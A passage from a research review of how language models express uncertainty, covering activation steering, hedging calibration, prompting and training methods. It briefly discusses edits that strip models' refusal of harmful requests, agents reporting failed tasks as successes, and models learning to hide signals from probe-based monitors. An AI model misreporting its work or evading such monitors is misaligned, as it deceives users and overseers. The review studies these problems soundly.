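| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, the error roughly doubles on a new dataset, and for GPT-5 it rises from 0.11 to 0.26. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Ji and colleagues steer, has the largest error of the 13. Its confidence when it uses a given hedge varies between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean. If its average confidence when it says "probably" is 0.6, its confidence on a particular dataset would typically fall between 0.36 and 0.84.

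Gemini-3.1-Pro's error of only 0.12 on new datasets can also mislead, because its hedges all go with nearly the same confidence and any prediction near that value will be close. The last column is the most informative for MUC. Most models reliably separate hedged sentences from unhedged ones, but their ranking of the hedges by confidence mostly does not hold on a new task. A fix that only decides whether to hedge should therefore carry over better than one that aims for a particular degree of doubt.

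People assign different probabilities to the same words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 phrases from studies in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. The scale runs from "impossible" at 0 through "tossup" at 0.50 to "definite" at 0.99. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases and scored the answers with the human values.

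The human values predicted errors better than chance in 7 of 8 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on science questions, they beat semantic entropy by 5.6 points of AUROC, but on grade-school mathematics they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to phrases that imply different levels of doubt for models and for people. For example, models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people take it to mean.

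Their remedy, called VOCAL, learns a separate value for each phrase from the model's own record. It minimises

− z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

averaged over many answers, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average value of the phrases in the answer. If every answer contained one phrase, the best value would simply be the phrase's accuracy. A model that is right in 70 of 100 answers containing "possible" would get 0.70 for that word. For rare phrases, VOCAL also pulls the values of similar phrases together. Duan and colleagues report that the result predicts errors about as well as methods that need many samples. But the table helps only someone who has it. A person who reads "possible" will still hear something near the 42% average in the survey by Ulmer and colleagues.

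This matters for MUC because its judge is also a language model. Suppose the judge gives "possible" a verbal uncertainty of 0.30, in line with how the steered model uses the word, while people give it 0.58. If the internal uncertainty is 0.60, MUC computes a gap of 0.30 and steers the model to express more doubt, although its wording already conveyed almost the right uncertainty to people. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the judge examples based on human ratings. Gani and colleagues did so, and their judge's scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings of short texts. But a constant offset between the judge's scores and human ratings would change the gap MUC computes without lowering that correlation. Anyone tuning MUC should therefore check the average difference between the two for each kind of task.

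### What steering costs

Ji and colleagues measured the harm from steering on the same factual questions whose answers they were trying to improve. Work on other behaviours suggests that steering can also do damage elsewhere. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four chat models, including versions of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that Ji and colleagues used. Raj computed each direction as the difference in mean activations between matched examples and added it at one layer. Raj picked the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the drop in performance on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, then tested the same strength on new questions.

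With a budget of 1 percentage point, the best choice was no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 kept their effect and stayed within the budget on new data. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Interventions that stayed within this budget on the benchmarks used to choose the steering strength still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 of the GSM8K problems, and in 42 of the 56 cases the loss could be due to chance, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

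In free text, steering either way raised the models' hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0-to-4 scale. Raj built the steering direction from pairs of answers to choose between, so it may not control what a model writes freely. The VUF should have less of this problem, since Ji and colleagues derived it from written answers. But they steer at 12 to 17 layers in the smaller models, while Raj steered at one.

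MUC has an advantage here because it steers only the answers its detector flags. If the detector flags 30% of questions and steering lowers the score on those by 10 points, the overall score drops by 3 points. The drop may be smaller, because many flagged answers were already wrong.

Developers might still get better results from a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma models and found that no activation steering method was better overall than prompting for the behaviour. Methods that need no optimisation, which should include difference-in-means vectors like the VUF, generally did worse than learned ones. A fair comparison for MUC would therefore be a prompt that tells the model to hedge, used only when the detector fires.

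It is also hard to predict which other behaviours steering will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered 67 behaviours in three open models and found that the similarity between two behaviours' directions explains at most 23% of the variation in how much steering one changes the other. So a low cosine similarity between the VUF and a direction for flattery, for example, would not show that steering verbal uncertainty leaves flattery unchanged.

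How to weigh the method's drawbacks depends on its purpose. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) reviews 116 works and argues that researchers must separately measure factual correctness, faithfulness to a source, informativeness and coverage (the share of questions the model answers). The Llama-3.1-8B results illustrate the need for this, since MUC raises accuracy on the questions the model answers from 60% to 64% but lowers coverage from 81% to 72%.

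Huang's opening example shows another source of the repeated errors that MUC can't soften. A passage names the previous holder of an office, the user asks who holds it today, and the model copies the name every time. The answer matches the passage but is out of date, and a careful person would at least mention the date of the source.

Steering can also go the other way and try to make the model surer. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, describe such a method, USteer. At each token it measures how closely the activation lines up with the output vector of the token the model currently favours:

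g(z) = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

Here z is the activation after normalisation and w is the favoured token's output vector. USteer then moves the activation a small step in the direction that increases g. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by 2.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, with almost no loss of speed.

These gains are modest, but they are in correctness, which MUC isn't designed to improve. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy and speed, but not how the answers are worded. USteer strengthens whatever the model already favours, so the remaining errors may have higher token probabilities than before. A developer using both methods should measure internal uncertainty before applying USteer. Otherwise, the hedging would be matched to confidence that USteer had raised.

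### Agents

A coding agent asked to fix a bug might read files, edit one, run the tests, and end with "I fixed the bug, and all tests pass." The tool output shows whether the tests passed, but whether the bug is gone is a judgement, so the agent should express doubt only about the fix.

Semantic entropy can't be applied directly, because there is no short answer to sample ten times. The closest substitute would be to run the whole task ten times in separate copies of the environment and group the runs by how the resulting program behaves. If six runs produce the same behaviour and the other four all differ, the entropy is 1.23, or 0.53 after dividing by the maximum. If the report is unhedged, with a verbal uncertainty of 0.05, MUC would set α to 0.48. This follows the method closely, but it requires ten full runs, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be rehearsed.

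A probe takes less compute. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the activations of three coding models at the end of each action while they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. They averaged these activations over each task and trained a probe on the averages to predict whether the model would succeed. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, while calibrated token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same kind of task, so it is unclear how well it would do on a new kind. If the probe gave the bug fix a 35% chance of success, the uncertainty would be 0.65 and α would be 0.60.

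Other estimators work on single tool calls. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) summarises one called MICE, published in 2025. It decodes a provisional output from every layer, measures how similar each is to the final output, and trains a classifier on these similarities to predict whether the call is correct. The idea is that an output that forms gradually across the layers deserves more trust than one that appears suddenly at the last layer. MICE beat the baselines on a measure of how useful tool calls are, especially where errors have serious consequences.

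Confidence in each tool call doesn't easily translate into confidence in the whole task. If ten calls each independently have a 95% chance of being right and all must be right, the task succeeds about 60% of the time, but agents can notice and repair their mistakes. A tool call also has no wording to soften, so when confidence in a refund or a deletion is low, the sensible response is to hold the call back or ask the user.

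Knowing that a run will probably fail also doesn't tell a developer how to save it. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 runs by two agents and tried each of four kinds of correction at every step except the last, which gave about 82,000 alternative endings. They call this steering, but they insert messages into the agent's context, such as a critique or advice from a stronger model, rather than editing activations.

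Uncertainty identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but the signals that best detected failure were not the ones that found the step where a correction would help. The rank correlation between the two abilities was −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other. Interrupting runs that would have succeeded lowered their score by as much as 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale when the step was chosen at random. A monitor trained on the measured effect of each correction, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb, raised scores by 7.8 points on average.

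Pushing an agent's activations towards doubt in the middle of a task could change what it does next, for example by making it abandon a correct edit. It is safer to start steering at the first token of the final message, after the last action and its output. Steering there can't change whether the task succeeded. It only affects what the user believes about the result, and so whether they check the work.

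No one appears to have steered how an agent words its final report. The studies of agents predict success or correct the agent while it works. The VUF might not work on an agent's final report, which follows thousands of tokens of code and tool output, since Ji and colleagues extracted it at the end of short questions. A researcher could extract a new direction from hedged and unhedged reports on coding tasks with automatic tests, steer new reports by the probe's estimate, and count how many failed tasks the agent still reports as successes without a hedge. The most important baseline is a fixed warning shown to the user whenever the probe's estimate is low, because it requires no steering.

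## Whether the fix lasts, and training as an alternative

MUC does not change a model's weights. It adds the VUF to the activations while the model writes, and when a developer switches it off, the model goes back to hedging as it did before. This makes the method easy to undo, but the developer has to run it on every answer and probably has to set it up again for each new version of the model. The obvious alternatives are prompting, which needs only extra text, and training, which puts the change into the weights.

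### A vector belongs to one set of weights

The VUF is a vector in one model's activation space. Separately trained models use their coordinates differently, so a vector from Llama-3.1-8B has no meaning in Mistral-7B, even though both models' activations have the same number of coordinates. The vector is more likely to work in a fine-tuned version of the same model, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. The confidence vectors that Miao and Ungar took from base models, for example, still changed the ratings of instruction-tuned ones.

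Suppose an update turns a model's hedging direction by 60 degrees, but the developer keeps adding the old vector with an α of 0.70. The added vector's component along the new direction is now only 0.70 × cos 60° = 0.35, and its component at right angles is 0.70 × sin 60° = 0.61. The model hedges about half as much as the developer wanted, and the component at right angles may change something else.

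The developer would also have to check the layers, the probes, the error detector's thresholds and the strength limit, which differed a lot between the models that Ji and colleagues steered. According to Huang, researchers must test transfer to a new model or training stage separately, and applying a vector may take little compute, but only after a compute-heavy search over layers and strengths. An update to the model can require a new search.

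*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how much the results of the same method can vary between models. The researchers compared a vector for a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the task's own vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the four others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54, while three unrelated but meaningful directions reached 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction reached only 0.18, so a random-vector control like the one Ji and colleagues ran would have wrongly suggested that Qwen's vector was specific to its task.

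The same study found that subtracting the vector a few layers after adding it removed the task-specific effect. The effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network, so there was no sign that adding the vector early creates a state that persists without it. If hedging works the same way, developers have to keep the intervention on for as long as they want its effect.

No one appears to have published a test of an old hedging vector on updated or fine-tuned weights. A researcher could easily run one by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instruction data, saving a checkpoint every few hundred steps, and steering each checkpoint separately with the original VUF and a freshly extracted one. The difference in confident hallucinations between the two would show how quickly the original vector becomes less effective.

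### Steering written into the weights

The closest evidence comes from a different procedure. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the models further and measured what was left. To strengthen a behaviour, they changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

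W ← W + a d dᵀ W

Here d is a difference-in-means direction of length one and a is the strength. The edit multiplies the part of the matrix's output along d by 1 + a. With a minus sign the factor is 1 − a, so a = 1 removes that part. Glass and colleagues used the minus sign to stop the models from refusing harmful requests and the plus sign to make their answers shorter.

This edit can't build MUC into the weights, because it only rescales what is already there, while MUC adds an amount that changes from question to question.

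After the edit, each model went through two kinds of further training, separately. One was supervised fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers, and the other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward model trained on human preferences scores highly. The measure is

preservation = (original − after training) / (original − after edit)

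For instance, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of harmful requests originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after fine-tuning. The edit lowered the refusal rate by 95 percentage points, and 45 of those points remained after fine-tuning, or 47% of the effect.

| Model | Refusal removal kept after fine-tuning | Brevity kept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.18 |
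| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The mean of 0.73 for brevity comes from three Llamas that kept the whole effect and two other models that lost most or all of it. After RLHF, every model kept at least 89% of both effects. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method, because the data also differed.

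They attribute the losses to how strongly the training data opposes the edit. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples contained refusals, which was apparently enough to bring back much of the refusing. The explanation fits brevity less well, since two models lost it even though few examples directly opposed it.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights, so the old behaviour must have returned by another mechanism. A developer who checks only that the edit is still in place would miss this.

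Added hedging might survive fine-tuning less well than edits to refusal. If one refusal in a thousand examples can undo most of an edit, a fine-tuning set full of unhedged answers would train the model against hedging in nearly every example. This is a guess based on two other behaviours, but it is a good reason to test hedging again after any further training.

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a more flexible way to build steering into the weights. It trains a small part of the network to reproduce the effect of steering, so steering is needed only during training. The study reports that this uses less than a thirtieth of the compute of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that itself uses little compute, and needs far fewer examples. Hallucinations fell more where the activations for questions the model could answer moved further from those for questions it couldn't.

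Unlike a fixed edit, a trained subnetwork can respond differently to different questions, so in principle it could learn to add MUC's steering term α r by itself. But CASAL separates known questions from unknown ones, which is closer to deciding when to abstain than to expressing degrees of uncertainty. Its efficiency gain also doesn't show how long the change would survive later training.

### The case for faithful uncertainty as a goal

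In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona and colleagues make the most complete case for having models express their own uncertainty. They argue that developers have reduced factual errors mostly by giving models more facts, and much less by improving their ability to distinguish what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that making this distinction is hard in a way that more training may not fix.

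Their evidence is the AUROC of existing confidence measures, which mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation, a model at the low end of that range had to give up about half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to give up about 28% of them. The share lost falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above, which no method they know of reaches on such questions. MUC's error detector scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

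They address this by redefining a hallucination as an error that the model states without a suitable qualification. Suppose a model has well-calibrated confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers. If it must avoid errors, it has to withhold all 100, including the 60 that are correct, whereas if it can hedge, it can give them all and the reader knows to check them.

The goal is faithful uncertainty, meaning that the model answers flatly when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and hedges when it might well give a different one. The argument for this goal is again that it is feasible, since a model has access to its own uncertainty even when it can't tell which of its answers are true.

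I think the feasibility argument is weaker than it looks. A researcher can compute a model's confidence by sampling many answers, but that doesn't show the model can use the result while it writes one answer. Researchers also haven't agreed on what the internal state is, and Gani and colleagues found that how faithful a reasoning model appears depends heavily on the proxy used for that state. The new definition also doesn't reduce repeated errors. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and accept that only more knowledge will remove them.

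They list steering, as in the work of Ji and colleagues, among the promising routes, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. But some of the problems they describe favour training over a single steering vector. A useful hedge gives the reason for the doubt, and "it depends on what you meant" gives a different reason from "I don't recall". Adjusting one number α along one direction can't control which reason the model gives.

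Training also has problems. The simplest method is to fine-tune on examples of good hedging, but the labels stay fixed while the model's knowledge can change. If an example teaches the model to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know, it learns to express doubt it doesn't have. Yona and colleagues also worry that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names someone obscure, regardless of its internal uncertainty. Most tests would not detect this shortcut.

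### Prompting

Prompting avoids all of this because it changes no weights. In *MetaFaith*, the developer uses a carefully written master prompt to have one language model write instructions based on strategies from human metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), such as reflecting on how sure one is before answering. The developer then gives these instructions to the target model as a standing instruction. The method needs no access to the model's weights and uses the same prompt for all datasets.

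*MetaFaith* tested 19 models on 10 datasets. Faithfulness improved by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human raters preferred the new answers to ones from a plain request to express uncertainty. The study also found that established methods for matching confidence to accuracy could reduce faithfulness.

A later comparison gives a better idea of the usual gain. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten datasets, the prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.60 to 0.67 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.63. Much of Qwen's gain came from one dataset, where it rose from 0.07 to 0.70. Over the other nine, its average rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, and faithfulness fell on two of them. Accuracy dropped by 3 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. Several of the people who made MetaFaith ran this comparison, so a careless setup probably doesn't explain the modest gains.

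### Reinforcement learning with the model's own judgement

The comparison comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, RLMF, trains a model to put a faithful confidence score next to each sentence. A second model then turns the scores into hedges.

In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. The size of the change depends on an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. RLMF rewards faithfulness together with accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. It measures the model's confidence in each sentence by checking how consistently the model's sampled answers support it. This avoids the problem of fixed labels, because the target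 changes as the model does.

The new part is a bonus for self-knowledge. The model predicts what share of its scores are faithful, and the training compares this with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, RLMF multiplies that part of the advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model's prediction of the answer's faithfulness is more accurate. Suppose two answers are both 0.10 above average and 80% of the scores in each are faithful. The model predicted 90% for the first, so Z is 0.99 and the advantage becomes 0.199. It predicted 20% for the second, so Z is 0.64 and the advantage becomes 0.164. Training therefore reinforces the first answer more strongly.

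Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model to use the output format, then trained it on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested it on ten datasets. The table also includes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), a 2025 method by Bryan Eikema and colleagues that fine-tunes models on answers with hedges inserted by template.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
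|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the bonus | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, confidence scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

RLMF scores clearly higher on both models, and it still works well on mathematics and other tasks very different from its training questions. With MetaFaith prompts, the much larger GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.70.

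RLMF's claimed improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, where ordinary reinforcement learning left the model slightly less faithful than no training. On Llama, the improvement is 9%. The bonus may help only a little when ordinary reinforcement learning already works.

The choice of training questions also matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues used the questions where the model rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. With 2,000 random questions instead, Qwen's faithfulness still rose to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. Training can do far more damage than a prompt, and a faithfulness score alone wouldn't show it.

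The training target also depends on the model being trained, so a model could raise its faithfulness by giving the same answer every time and stating it with full confidence. The accuracy reward discourages this, and Liu and colleagues report similar faithfulness at every level of internal confidence, which is reassuring. But training did change the internal signal. For Llama, the Brier score, which here measures the squared gap between the model's internal confidence and whether it was right, fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

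Liu and colleagues criticise steering because it needs open weights and relies on probes fixed in advance, which may not suit new contexts. But they didn't run MUC as a baseline, which would be straightforward because both groups used Llama-3.1-8B and PopQA.

### Probe readings as the reward

Training a model to state its confidence may leave information in the activations unused. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own accuracy raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. But the 0.04 is for estimates the untrained models gave in words, while the 0.73 is for estimates a linear probe read from the trained models. The paper acknowledges this difference, which means the increase doesn't show how much better a model gets at stating its confidence.

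*When Words Fall Short* (2026) compares an estimator that reads a model's activations with stated confidence trained by reinforcement learning. The estimator was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC higher by 0.161 on familiar kinds of question and by 0.078 on new ones. The study then uses the estimator's readings as part of the reward for training the model, freezing the estimator while the model trains, and alternates between updating the two.

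Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as rewards to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web search. One pair of probes finds claims and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model is separately prompted to maintain, retract or correct it, and another pair of probes grades its response. The reward combines this grade with checks for readability and relevance.

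The main result, 58% fewer hallucinations, requires running the probes at test time. For each suspect claim, the model writes 32 candidate corrections and the probes select among them.

| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10% |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more careful | 35% |
| Corrections resolve the false claims they address | 13% |

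Only the 10% reduction in false claims lasts without the probes. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the reduction doesn't come from saying less. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and its corrections placed in the text, achieved a reduction of about 31%, three times what training alone did. This is the most discouraging result covered here for anyone hoping to train a run-time fix into the weights. But it concerns false claims, and a model trained to hedge might keep more of the benefit, because changing how a model words a claim is presumably easier than changing its beliefs.

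Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards over the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the largest change was a 2-point drop on MMLU. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

### Does the signal stay readable?

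A model trained against a probe might learn to score well on it without doing what the probe was meant to measure, and the developer could then no longer use the probe as a reward or a monitor. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues computed the reward on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing its activations alone.

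They then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's, and the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. The probes that find false claims also still worked on the trained model's activations: 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they flagged 56% to 61% of all false claims.

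This is encouraging, and it comes closest to testing an old readout on new weights. But the check of the reward probes covers only one training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues write that more optimisation could change the result. Because the reward came from a frozen copy, the experiment also doesn't test what happens when a model trains against probes on its own activations, where hiding the signal would be rewarded. And even if a probe still reads a signal, a steering vector may no longer control it.

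A developer could apply the same design to hedging by having a frozen copy of the model estimate internal uncertainty and rewarding answers whose wording matches that estimate. It would be sensible to keep at least one uncertainty probe out of the reward as an independent check on the trained model.

### Where hedging habits come from

Whether a trained habit lasts depends partly on where such habits come from. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of text, all of it in Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century.

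Their proxy for internal uncertainty is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. They gave the model 92 prompts about real historical events and 92 about invented ones. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events and 74.7 for the invented ones, so the model's predictions do reflect the difference. Perplexity was highest, at 132.8, for real people doing invented things. One example in the supplement has Su Shi, an 11th-century scholar, passing his examination and presenting the court with the art of flight.

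The model, however, hedged more often on familiar questions. Expressions such as "not known" or "never heard of" appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to a courtesy the model learned from the old texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then answers in confident detail.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The comparison uses seven snapshots of a single training run, which aren't independent, and Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also counted keywords, which can't distinguish polite phrasing from real doubt. Perplexity on a prompt measures how unusual the prompt is, which isn't quite the same as how unsure the model is about its answer.

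They found no link between hedging and familiarity in seven other models, four English and three Japanese, with up to 1.56 billion parameters. They conclude that the ability to say "I don't know" does not emerge from language modelling and needs explicit training. That goes well beyond the evidence. The tests on the English models used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions. The largest of these models, GPT-2 XL, hedged on 2.7% of the familiar questions and 4.7% of the unfamiliar ones. The rate nearly doubled in the expected direction, but the test was too small to rule out chance. GPT-2 XL is also far smaller than the models Ji and colleagues steered, and no model in the study received the kind of training they say is needed.

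The narrower claim, that models pick up the hedging style of their training text, is much easier to believe. It also raises the question of whether the VUF represents uncertainty or only a style of speech. If someone extracted a hedging direction from the Classical Chinese model by comparing questions it hedges on with questions it answers flatly, the direction might well represent courtly dialogue. Steering along it would add humble set phrases, and a judge that looks only at wording would score them as uncertainty.

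Later training teaches chat models the phrases they use to express doubt, but Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that it also damages the base model's uncertainty signal and makes models more confident. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and coauthors found that the preference data used in such training favours answers without hedges. If so, each new round of preference training tends to reduce whatever hedging a developer has added. *Wired for Overconfidence* proposes comparing the circuits behind inflated confidence before and after each stage of training, which would show which stage introduces the problem.

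### Steering, prompting and training compared

| Method | Set-up | How to undo it | Side effects measured | Evidence that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at run time (MUC) | Vectors, layers, strengths and thresholds for each model | Switch it off | Some correct answers become refusals | No test on updated weights |
| Steering built into the weights (Glass and colleagues) | One edit, nothing extra per answer | Restore the old weights | Full-strength amplification gave broken output | Fine-tuning left 31% of one effect and 73% of another |
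| Prompting (*MetaFaith*) | One prompt, no access to weights | Delete the prompt | Accuracy 3 to 4 points lower in two models | Same method worked on 19 models |
| Reinforcement learning (RLMF) | 2,000 questions with many sampled answers, then a rewriting model | Restore the old weights | Accuracy down to 23% in Qwen with random questions, none lost with selected ones | Holds on ten datasets, no test after further training |
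| Probes as rewards (Prasad and colleagues) | Labelled claims, four probes and a training run | Restore the old weights | 2 points lost on MMLU | 10% fewer hallucinations without the probes, no test after further training |

Prompting is the option most likely to carry over to a new model, because a prompt is text and doesn't refer to particular weights. But it is the weakest option on faithfulness. Still, a developer who can't train the model has little reason to start with anything else.

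On present evidence, RLMF looks stronger than MUC for a company that trains its own models. It gives larger gains in faithfulness, needs no intervention in the activations and didn't reduce accuracy with well-chosen questions. However, its rewriting step adds a second model at run time, unless plain confidence scores are enough. Training also makes mistakes harder to reverse. A developer can turn steering off within minutes for the kind of question where it causes trouble, but has to go back to an earlier checkpoint if a trained model has lost half its accuracy.

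Steering is still useful during development, because developers can use MUC to test levels of hedging on real users and choose one before training the model to use it. Once the hedging is in the weights, whether it lasts probably depends on how many unhedged answers the next round of training data contains.
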